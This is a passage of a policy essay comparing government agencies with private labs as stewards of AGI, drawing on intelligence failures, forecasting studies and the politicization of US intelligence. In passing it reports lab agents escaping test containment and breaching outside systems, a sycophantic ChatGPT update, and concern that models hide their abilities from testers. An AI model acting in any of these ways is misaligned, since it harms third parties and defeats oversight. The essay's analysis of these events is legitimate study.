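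The labs' duty to submit to outside audits is even weaker. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits of developers' compliance with its safety rules. The frontier AI law he signed a year later instead requires the largest labs to disclose how they use outside assessors. California's new privacy regulations do require annual cybersecurity audits, with the first reports from the largest businesses due in April 2028, but those audits concern the protection of personal information and need not examine what a lab's agents did during a test. The frontier AI law's penalties are also unlikely to deter the labs, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and investors recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

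### What a classified project would have had to publish

These failures show that lab leaders have governed themselves poorly. Directors could not remove a chief executive, employees signed away their right to criticize, and companies missed break-ins by their own software for weeks or months. But the failures alone don't justify a government takeover of the labs, because they don't show that an agency would have prevented the breaches or been more open about them.

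An agency might have contained the agents better by testing them on an isolated network, but a private lab can do that too. The failure also had familiar causes, such as an alert that staff misjudged and a contractor's error. The CIA's hacking unit lost its tools through equally basic mistakes.

Disclosure is a point in the labs' favor. A classified project would have had to inform the congressional intelligence committees of a significant failure, and federal agencies generally have seven days to tell Congress about a major computer security incident, but neither has to report to the public. About five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it published a 38-page report and METR published a 91-page one. The public waited more than two and a half years to read parts of the CIA's review of its stolen tools, and could read them only because a senator released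 them. If a classified project damaged a company's systems, even that company might never learn who did it.

Still, the committees would have had powers that METR lacked, including subpoenas and control over the project's budget. The labs also disclosed their failures when it was relatively easy to do so. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI's admission made it easier for Anthropic to follow. A law could require such reports and give investigators a right of entry while leaving the labs privately owned.

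The Australian government's conduct in the Medicare case was mixed. Its systems did not detect the breach. Staff at Services Australia, the civilian agency that runs the portal, did not see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach without the government's agreement. The country's signals intelligence agency did better, contacting OpenAI the day after it learned of the breach. These details are public because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them in November. If the same agent had belonged to a Pentagon project, the breach would have been an intrusion by the American government into an ally's computers, and that government would have had a stronger reason than OpenAI did to keep it quiet.

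## How well agencies and labs judge new kinds of danger

OpenAI had signs of its agents' misbehavior for almost two months before it understood them. The agencies have also misread evidence, sometimes with worse consequences. In their two best-known errors about weapons, they believed Iraq had an arsenal that did not exist and were slow to recognize a huge Soviet arsenal.

### The Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as war approached, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. Officials like to have about three months to write an estimate, but they finished this one in under three weeks, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). They skipped the usual review by outside experts, and one senior official expected those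 experts to be an "amen chorus". The agencies stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

The analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq. It had kept weapons programs secret before the 1991 Gulf War, lied about them afterwards, and come closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had realized. But United Nations inspectors left in 1998, and from then on the agencies had no informant inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Most of what the analysts knew was more than ten years old.

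They filled the gap by assuming that Iraq's weapons programs continued, and they let no evidence count against that assumption. If an informant said the programs had ended, analysts concluded that he was lying or ignorant. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign of weapons work at a suspected site, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. International nuclear inspectors concluded that some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy fitted its explanation that they were for artillery rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the other side, but nobody used them.

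The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that analysts had based judgments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in them. The analysts thought a particular tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because of the truck, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in early 2002. Largely because of that judgment, they concluded that Iraq had restarted production and might hold as much as 500 tons. If each of three such steps has a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34 percent.

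The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mostly from one informant, code-named Curveball, to whom American intelligence had no direct access. He later admitted inventing the story.

A presidential commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and former Senator Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to show how much of the analysis rested on assumptions, as Salon (2005) reported. The agencies admitted in their estimate that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programs, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, but the headline judgments did not reflect that admission. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. According to the Carnegie Endowment's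 *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, the sudden change from earlier assessments suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

Some officials were closer to the truth. The Air Force doubted that Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading germs, the Energy Department's experts doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear program. These dissents appeared in the estimate because separate agencies had written it together. A single AGI project that assessed its own dangers might have nobody in a position to dissent.

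According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also thought American intelligence on other countries' weapons programs, including those of North Korea and Iran, was not much better. If so, the Iraq error was part of a wider problem and not only the result of a rushed estimate.

### The Soviet program the agencies missed

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organization set up in the early 1970s that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. At its height, the whole Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on smallpox, plague and antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

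In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence correctly suspected the laboratory within a year, but respected outside scientists found the meat story plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

The agencies had suspected some sites, but they did not understand the size or purpose of the civilian network until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not show whether the tanks inside held vaccine or a weapon. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use, so some Western experts found it hard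 to believe that Moscow valued them so highly.

During those same years, the US government made an accusation about biological weapons that was probably false. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced evidence that Soviet-backed forces were using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Villagers there had described a "yellow rain", which independent scientists later identified as bee droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge.

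A foreign AGI project would be at least as hard to assess as Biopreparat, because a data center looks much the same in satellite images whatever it is used to train. Analysts could miss a project, or they could assume that one exists and treat every shipment of chips as proof.

### Why famous failures mislead

The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, judged that the most important failure before the attacks was a failure of imagination. Officials knew that al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans but had not worked through how terrorists might use airliners as weapons. Critics said the agencies should have "connected the dots". In the estimate of Iraq's weapons programs a year after the attacks, analysts linked pieces of evidence that did not belong together, and the Senate Intelligence Committee thought the criticism had probably strengthened their bias.

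The political scientist Richard Betts explained this difficulty in 1978 in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous. An agency that issues warnings more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will start to ignore it. Reforms that reduce one kind of error therefore tend to increase the other.

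Betts also pointed out that successes attract little notice. If a warning leads a government to act and the attack never comes, there may be nothing to investigate, and the warning may even look mistaken. An agency that got 95 percent of 2,000 important judgments right would still have made 100 mistakes for commissions of inquiry to investigate.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, studied the CIA's failure to foresee Iran's revolution and later its errors on Iraq. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he criticized inquiries for looking only at failures. Analysts who relied on old assumptions about Iraq were wrong, but analysts also rely on old assumptions when they are right, so inquiries would have to study both cases to learn how much harm the habit does. He thought the analysts' inferences about Iraq were reasonable, given how Saddam Hussein had behaved. Better methods would probably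 have made them less certain, but would not have convinced them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

This is a good defense of the agencies' general competence, but it is less reassuring about AGI, where one confident mistake could outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct forecasts.

### Scoring the analysts

Researchers can avoid this bias by scoring every forecast, including the ones nobody remembers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this with 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The unit's 15 analysts had attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts written between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened.

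The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. They tended to be underconfident, especially on hard or important questions, whereas the judgments in the Iraq estimate had been far too confident.

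Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to have a number and those whose outcome was unclear. When they added each group back, using middling values for what was missing, the score worsened only to between 0.09 and 0.10. The bigger uncertainty is how hard the questions were. In one example, analysts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months, a forecast most informed people might have got right. Nobody else forecast the same events, so we can't tell from the study whether the analysts beat an attentive newspaper reader. The forecasts also covered no more than about a year.

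Other officials did much worse in surveys. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman collected about 60,000 judgments from some 1,900 national security officials in more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). They were especially likely to think false statements were true, though two minutes of training significantly improved their accuracy (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

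The two results are compatible. Friedman's officials answered survey questions, while the Canadian analysts wrote about countries they knew and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Review and specialist knowledge may explain the difference. But analysts would only advise on AGI, and the officials who acted on their advice would be more like those in Friedman's survey.

### Markets and amateurs

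American analysts once had a way to score their own forecasts. In 2010 the intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network, where staff bought and sold shares in future events using points instead of money. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tests a bomb and nothing otherwise. If that share trades at 0.6 points, the traders collectively estimate the chance of a test at about 60 percent.

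*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market with 41 well-regarded intelligence reports. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 events. On average, the market's forecasts were about 11 percentage points closer to what happened than these estimates were.

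David Mandel, the psychologist who led the Canadian study, found a serious problem with treating that apparent advantage as evidence for the market. The five readers had given their own forecasts before interpreting the reports, and their interpretations strongly resembled those forecasts. Mandel (2019) calculated in *Too soon to tell* that the readers' own forecasts scored 0.194, almost as good as the market's 0.188, while their interpretations of the reports scored 0.252. The reports may have been worse than the market, or the readers may have struggled to turn them into numbers.

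A similar doubt applies to the claim that talented amateurs beat spies by 30 percent. The claim comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by the intelligence agencies. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The best forecasters tended to be intelligent, politically informed and open-minded, and training and teamwork helped. Skill was fairly stable over time, so the best were not just lucky.

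Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that its best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the project combined its forecasts with a formula while the agencies used a market that seems to have had little trading. When the project's volunteers used their own market, they did about as well as the analysts (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*). Even a tie reflects poorly on the agencies, because their analysts had access to secret information that the volunteers lacked.

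The agencies made little use of either method. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but by one official's estimate only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it, and its funding ran out in 2020. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these efforts. Sixty percent named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, and 56 percent named a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. A crowd forecast gives a senior expert's opinion no extra weight, and a recorded number makes it easier to prove an analyst wrong. Mandel and Irwin write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy, so they do not know how reliable their forecasts are.

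### Scoring the lab leaders

Nobody has scored the labs' predictions as thoroughly as Mandel and Barnes scored Canadian intelligence analysts' predictions. Lab leaders make many public forecasts but seldom attach probabilities or define their terms. Even so, the dates for some of these forecasts have passed.

| Who and when | Forecast or warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | The full version of its text generator GPT-2 was too open to misuse to release at once | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
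| Amodei, July 2023 | Within two to three years, AI might supply the missing steps for large biological attacks | In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out serious help from its newest model |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | AI beat most people on many tests by then, but still could not do most jobs alone |
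| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output | Programmers took up agents quickly, but a wider effect on output was hard to find |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code in three to six months | In October he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, but it was not true of the industry |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 would likely bring systems that could find new insights | By early 2026 AI had helped to prove several previously unsolved mathematical results |

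Musk was wrong, and Amodei's forecast about code was wrong for the industry as a whole. Altman's forecast for 2026 was right, and Amodei's warning about biology was at least partly right, although the evidence came from Anthropic's own tests. The GPT-2 case is harder to judge, because the delay may have been needless or may have given people time to prepare. The table lists predictions that people remember, so it has the same bias as a list of famous intelligence failures. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, made a more useful kind of forecast, giving human-level AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. He has held that view for more than a decade, but the date has not yet come.

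People with a good record of forecasting world politics have sometimes predicted the speed of AI progress less accurately than the labs. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. One question is not enough to show who forecasts best.

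Lab leaders have an advantage in judging new dangers because they see unreleased models and know what the next one will cost to train. They also have a reason to exaggerate, since forecasts of rapid progress help them attract investors. A lab's warning is more believable when the lab gives up sales because of it, as Anthropic did by keeping Mythos from most customers. Agencies have a reason to exaggerate too, because a frightening threat can protect their budgets.

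The labs have been less reliable at judging whether their own precautions would work. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The formal tests and user ratings looked good, but the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, and for about 16 hours the chatbot posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. In 2026 the precautions around OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests also failed.

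In these cases the company misjudged something it had built and could examine. A steward of AGI would have to judge a system that might be better than its testers at finding gaps in the tests.

### What carries over to AGI

The Canadian analysts forecast elections, wars and alliances, which have many precedents and whose outcomes soon become clear. AGI has no close precedent, and a steward may not get a second chance after a bad forecast. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* explains that many scholars think small errors compound over time and make long-range prediction much harder. Expertise may still help with some long-range questions. Tetlock and his colleagues found that over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not changes to national borders.

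The agencies' experience should be most useful for questions about other governments, such as whether China is preparing to steal a model or has a secret AGI project. It helps much less in judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. That takes people who have trained and tested such systems, and most of them work for the labs. A government project could hire them, but its managers would still have to listen to them, and the managers of the Iraq estimate did not encourage dissent.

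Better habits of judgment might carry over to new dangers more easily than knowledge does. Either steward could record its forecasts as probabilities, have outsiders score them, and pay someone to argue that the main assumption is wrong. The agencies' existing methods would need testing first. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the intelligence profession's standards are based more on respected insiders' opinions than on experiments, and that some of those standards may make analysis worse.

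The agencies have published little about the dangers of AGI itself. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, listed "runaway AI" among possible threats to humanity's survival in its long-range report *Global Trends 2040*. The intelligence director's annual threat assessment of March 2025 dealt mainly with what rivals might do with AI. It said China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That August the director's office announced that it was closing the group that produced the *Global Trends* reports and accused the group of pursuing a political agenda.

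The NSA's tests of frontier models are classified, so outsiders cannot use them to score the agency's judgment. The Fable 5 affair is weak evidence of whether the agencies could have found the problem themselves, since the warning reportedly came from Amazon. Outsiders also cannot score the judgment of Clayton's task force unless its coming report includes forecasts with dates and probabilities.

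## Loyalty tests and political control of agency leadership

The analysts and testers who judge AGI's dangers will work for someone who can dismiss them. In an agency, that person usually works for the president. An agency is politicized when those in office shape its staffing, findings or use of its powers to serve their own political interests. They can appoint loyalists, dismiss officials who disagree, revoke security clearances or press analysts to change a conclusion. Officials who keep their jobs may then censor themselves.

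### Why leaders bend intelligence

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders put pressure on intelligence findings because they want to use them in public. He made this argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), and in the book that grew out of it, *Fixing the Facts* (2011). A president can ignore any report he dislikes, so he would have little reason to risk a scandal by having one changed if it were going to stay private. People assume that secret agencies know things nobody else does, so an agency's support is unusually persuasive, but only if the report leaves out the doubts and dissents.

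Rovner expects leaders to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed to a disputed policy and some group at home is strong enough to damage the policy or their careers. In 1964, analysts challenged the reasoning behind American involvement in Vietnam, and President Johnson's officials simply ignored them. Johnson had not yet committed himself firmly, and he faced little opposition. By 1967 he had staked his presidency on wearing the enemy down and faced a growing antiwar movement. When the CIA concluded that the enemy was much larger than the military claimed, the White House forced the agency to accept the military's lower number.

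Pressure can also be indirect. In 1976 President Ford, under attack from the right of his own party, let a group of outside hardliners formally challenge the agencies' estimates of Soviet forces. Rovner thinks analysts could tell from this which way to shift their estimates. He also counts the Iraq estimate as politicization, because the agencies' judgments became more ominous in late 2002 without new information to justify it. The Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed, but indirect pressure leaves less evidence than direct orders.

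Rovner looks first for documents that show pressure, so that he doesn't count every disagreement as politicization. If he finds none, he requires complaints from several people, a sudden departure from normal methods, and a report that hides uncertainty or dissent.

In *What They Want to Hear*, Julia Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under both Biden and Trump, adds retaliation, which punishes people instead of changing a particular report. She points out that most intelligence jobs require a clearance, so revoking a few can frighten many people whose livelihoods depend on one. She also admits giving way herself in Baghdad in 2005, when a general who was about to brief the president deleted a graph of rising attacks from her laptop and she printed what was left. Self-censorship is even harder to document than such a deletion, because a warning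 that nobody writes leaves no record.

Elected leaders may still choose their own officials, set priorities, ask hard questions and reject the advice they get. In the SMU interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, Rovner describes close contact between analysts and policymakers as routine and necessary. President Obama had the right to push out his first intelligence director, Dennis Blair, in 2010. A president goes too far when he makes an agency change its account of the facts or use its powers against his opponents. A dismissal alone doesn't show whether he has done either, so the timing, the stated reason and the law also matter.

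### The dismissals of 2025

| Date in 2025 | Officials removed | Reason the administration gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | About 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's | "Changing priorities" |
| January 27 | The three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | None in public |
| January 31 | Several of the FBI's most senior officials | The Justice Department did not trust them to help carry out the president's agenda |
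| April 3 | NSA director Timothy Haugh and his deputy, Wendy Noble | None in public |
| May | Mike Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof, who led the National Intelligence Council | Opposition to Trump |
| August 22 | Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | None in public |

The first two rows concern overseers. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. Two of the privacy board's members won their case in May 2025, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. Meanwhile, the board had one member left, too few to vote.

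In January, the Justice Department also demanded that the FBI name everyone who had worked on the January 6 cases. Brian Driscoll, then the acting director, resisted. Kash Patel, who became director in February, dismissed him in August. Driscoll and two other former officials then sued, alleging that Patel had said his own job depended on firing agents who had worked on cases against Trump. Patel told senators that the FBI dismisses people only for breaking the law, their oath or its standards. The demand for names is not in dispute.

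Haugh's removal matters most for AI because the NSA director now decides which models the June 2026 order covers. Laura Loomer, an activist who has promoted conspiracy theories, wrote that Haugh and Noble had been disloyal to Trump and thanked Trump for acting on her "vetting materials", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. Asked whether she had recommended the dismissals, Trump said he sometimes listened to her recommendations. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and retired Air Force general, said Haugh had been doing a superb job. If Loomer's account is right, a private citizen helped get the NSA director fired for alleged disloyalty.

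The dismissals at the National Intelligence Council come closest to Rovner's model. Trump had publicly claimed that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua, and used that claim to deport Venezuelans under a 1798 law. Opponents were fighting the deportations in court. The council concluded that the government was not directing the gang. Curlee, who had sent the council the original question, writes that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, pressed Collins to "rethink" the finding, and that Collins refused. A week after the memo became public, Gabbard dismissed him and his deputy. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reports that her office accused them of opposing Trump but offered no examples. The finding stood, but the council's next chair knew that Collins had been dismissed after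 refusing to change it.

The evidence about Kruse is weaker. His agency had produced a preliminary assessment that American air strikes in June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while Trump was saying that they had obliterated it. Curlee treats this as the reason Kruse was fired. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) notes the connection but reports that the reasons were unclear, and two Navy officers with no known part in the assessment lost their posts the same day. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without an explanation he could only assume a political motive. Staff who are given no explanation will tend to assume the same, whatever the true reason was.

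The administration also dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. Aschenbrenner's case for a government AGI project relies on generals refusing illegal orders, and these lawyers tell generals which orders are illegal.

### The administration's defense

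Administration officials say they are removing politics from intelligence. CIA director John Ratcliffe told a Cabinet meeting that he was restructuring the agency to eliminate the "well-documented politicization" of the past, Just Security reported. There is some evidence for their claim of past politicization. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and an FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in the process. The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the wider investigation, but he also found the agents' explanations for the errors unsatisfactory.

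Trump also gave a reason for his first round of clearance revocations, which Curlee counts as 51. Just before the 2020 election, former intelligence officers signed a letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, though they admitted they had no evidence. Trump accused them of using the intelligence agencies' standing to influence an election. Republicans' anger was understandable, but the signers were private citizens by then, and a rule that retired officers may lose their clearances for political statements would discourage criticism of any president.

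Ratcliffe also ordered a review of the agencies' conclusion that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2016. Curlee accepts several of the review's criticisms, including that the analysts worked too fast and that senior managers included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over analysts' objections. But she says the Senate Intelligence Committee examined the conclusion and supported it, with Republican votes. She also thinks a fair review did not require a criminal investigation of John Brennan, who was CIA director when the agencies reached the conclusion.

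In early 2026 the CIA withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, and Ratcliffe said they had not met standards of objectivity. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, examined one of them, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and judged its analysis strong. An agency should be able to withdraw bad work, but Curlee suggests that Congress require a written reason for each withdrawal, which would let the intelligence committees tell whether a report was withdrawn for its quality or for political reasons.

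Pressure on intelligence predates Trump. In *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?*, Rovner discussed complaints in 2015, under Obama, that the military's Central Command was making analysts' reports on the war against the Islamic State more optimistic. A House Republican task force later found that it had. In this case, the Pentagon's inspector general, who was independent of the command, could also examine the files. He found that nobody had deliberately falsified intelligence, but he criticized the command's managers.

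It is uncertain how much self-censorship has followed. Curlee thinks officers have learned to keep quiet, and that their silence partly explains why the White House seemed surprised by Iran's response to the war that began in February 2026. But according to Just Security, Trump reportedly received warnings about the risks before the war, and American assessments continued to complicate his claims about Iran's nuclear program. Some analysts evidently kept delivering bad news, so the larger problem may have been the officials who received it.

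### Three intelligence directors in one summer

Gabbard announced her resignation on May 22, 2026, saying that her husband had cancer. She had disagreed with Trump about Iran. When she assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, he said, "I don't care what she said," according to Fox News' *Why Trump picked Bill Pulte to lead US intelligence*. No public evidence contradicts the reason she gave for leaving.

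Trump first said that Gabbard's deputy, Aaron Lukas, a career intelligence official, would fill in. On June 2 he instead chose Bill Pulte, the head of the agency that regulates housing finance, who kept that job. In *New acting spy chief will be Bill Pulte*, Boak (2026) reports that Trump praised Pulte's handling of sensitive matters and of more than $10 trillion at two mortgage companies. Pulte had no known background in intelligence. At the housing agency, he had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud. i24NEWS's *Trump assigns housing chief Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Pulte had asked Trump for the post and promised to champion the president's foreign policy.

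By law, a nominee for intelligence director must have national security experience and win Senate confirmation, but an acting director can serve for up to 210 days without a vote. Jewish Insider's *Senate Republicans skeptical of Bill Pulte as intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Senator John Cornyn, a Republican on the intelligence committee, said he saw no evidence that Pulte was qualified, and that Senator Bill Cassidy agreed. Both had just lost primaries to Trump-backed challengers, so they had little to fear from him. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, warned against a "weaponized" intelligence director. Democrats refused to renew Section 702 while Pulte had the job, and the law lapsed, but this did not stop the appointment.

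Pulte's supporters argued that the office needed an outsider. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had long wanted to shrink it, and Trump told the Wall Street Journal that it employed many people who shouldn't be there. By June 19 Pulte was in charge, and Reed (2026) reported in *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications* that Jay Clayton's confirmation hearing would not go ahead as planned. Pulte carried out several rounds of layoffs.

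On July 16, during Pulte's tenure, Trump gave a televised address accusing China of interfering in the 2020 election. The White House released raw intelligence to support the accusation, although the agencies had jointly concluded that China had not tried to affect the result. Curlee describes one three-page CIA note in the release that had no date, no named author or office, and no description of its sources. A president may lawfully declassify such material, and the public may benefit from seeing it. But readers could not tell how reliable the sources were, and the officials who could have told them worked for Trump.

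The Senate confirmed Clayton at the end of July by 51 votes to 47 (Townhall, *Tulsi Gabbard's Successor Officially Sworn In*, 2026). Democrats objected to his stance on the 2020 election (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, *Jay Clayton sworn in as US director of national intelligence*, 2026). He took the oath on August 3 and said nobody should use the agencies' work for political purposes (Guldogan, *Jay Clayton sworn in as 9th US director of national intelligence*, 2026). He had limited intelligence experience himself, but both parties preferred him to Pulte, according to Turan (*Jay Clayton officially sworn in as US director of national intelligence*, 2026). Two months later Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

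### The officials who refused Nixon

Officials sometimes refuse a president. In June 1970 Nixon, who thought the intelligence agencies knew too little about violent radicals, asked their heads to propose stronger measures. His aide Tom Huston turned their proposals into the Huston Plan, which would have let the agencies resume opening mail, break into homes and offices, expand wiretapping and recruit more campus informants. Huston told Nixon in writing that the break-ins would be illegal, and Nixon approved the plan anyway.

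J. Edgar Hoover had signed the agencies' joint report but added footnotes opposing most of the new measures. The heads of the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had raised no such objection. After Nixon approved the plan, Hoover complained to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had known nothing about it, and Mitchell persuaded Nixon to withdraw it.

Hoover was an unlikely defender of civil liberties, since his agents had carried out illegal break-ins for decades. He seems to have refused because he worried about exposure, about taking the blame without a written order, and about other agencies intruding on the FBI's territory. He could refuse because Nixon did not dare dismiss him, but the same independence had let him run COINTELPRO. Protecting an agency's head from the president therefore makes it easier to refuse improper orders, but it can also leave a bad head free to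 abuse the agency's powers unless someone else can remove him.

After Hoover died in May 1972, Nixon appointed L. Patrick Gray, a loyal Justice Department official, as acting director of the FBI. During the Watergate investigation, Gray gave FBI files to the White House counsel and burned papers from the safe of one of the burglary's organizers. The FBI still had the same agents and legal powers as in 1970. Congress responded in 1976 by limiting directors to a single ten-year term, meant to outlast any one president. A president can still dismiss a director before the term ends.

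Others resisted more honorably. Vernon Walters, the CIA's deputy director, at first relayed a White House request that the FBI limit its Watergate inquiry, but within two weeks he told the FBI that the CIA had no reason to object to the inquiry. He also refused to pay the burglars from CIA funds. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, gave up their posts rather than carry out Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed him that evening. The two refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but because the public knew about the order, they caused an outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If the head of a classified AGI project resigned over an illegal instruction, the public might be told only that the resignation was for personal reasons.

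### Whoever commands next

People who trust an agency with AGI are also trusting everyone who may later command it. Clayton is the ninth confirmed intelligence director since 2005, so the post has changed hands about every two and a half years. A ten-year AGI project would have at least two presidents and, at that rate, about four directors. Congress could give the project to a director it admired and then have no say over an acting successor for months. Pulte had the job for about six weeks and laid off many of the staff. That would also be enough time to copy a model or replace the people who test it.

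Rovner's two conditions, a public commitment and powerful critics, would probably both hold for a president who had promised that a national project would be safe and would beat China. An official test showing that the model hid its abilities would then threaten him as the CIA's count of enemy soldiers threatened Johnson. Rovner thinks that enough political pressure can overcome any organizational design. If he is right, moving the testers to a different department may not solve the problem.

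Some protections might still make interference harder. Congress could allow only a confirmed deputy to fill a vacancy, require that test results go to its committees and the president at the same time, and make the findings of clearance appeal panels binding, as Curlee proposes. But the inspectors general also had legal protection, and they were fired by email in one evening. Controls that physically require several people to approve access to a model would be harder to override, at least until a president replaced enough of those people.

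### Founders who cannot be voted out

Presidents can't dismiss lab leaders, which is an advantage of private control. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep his job, while a general who did the same would probably have lost his. The government can still punish a lab in other ways, as it did with Anthropic.

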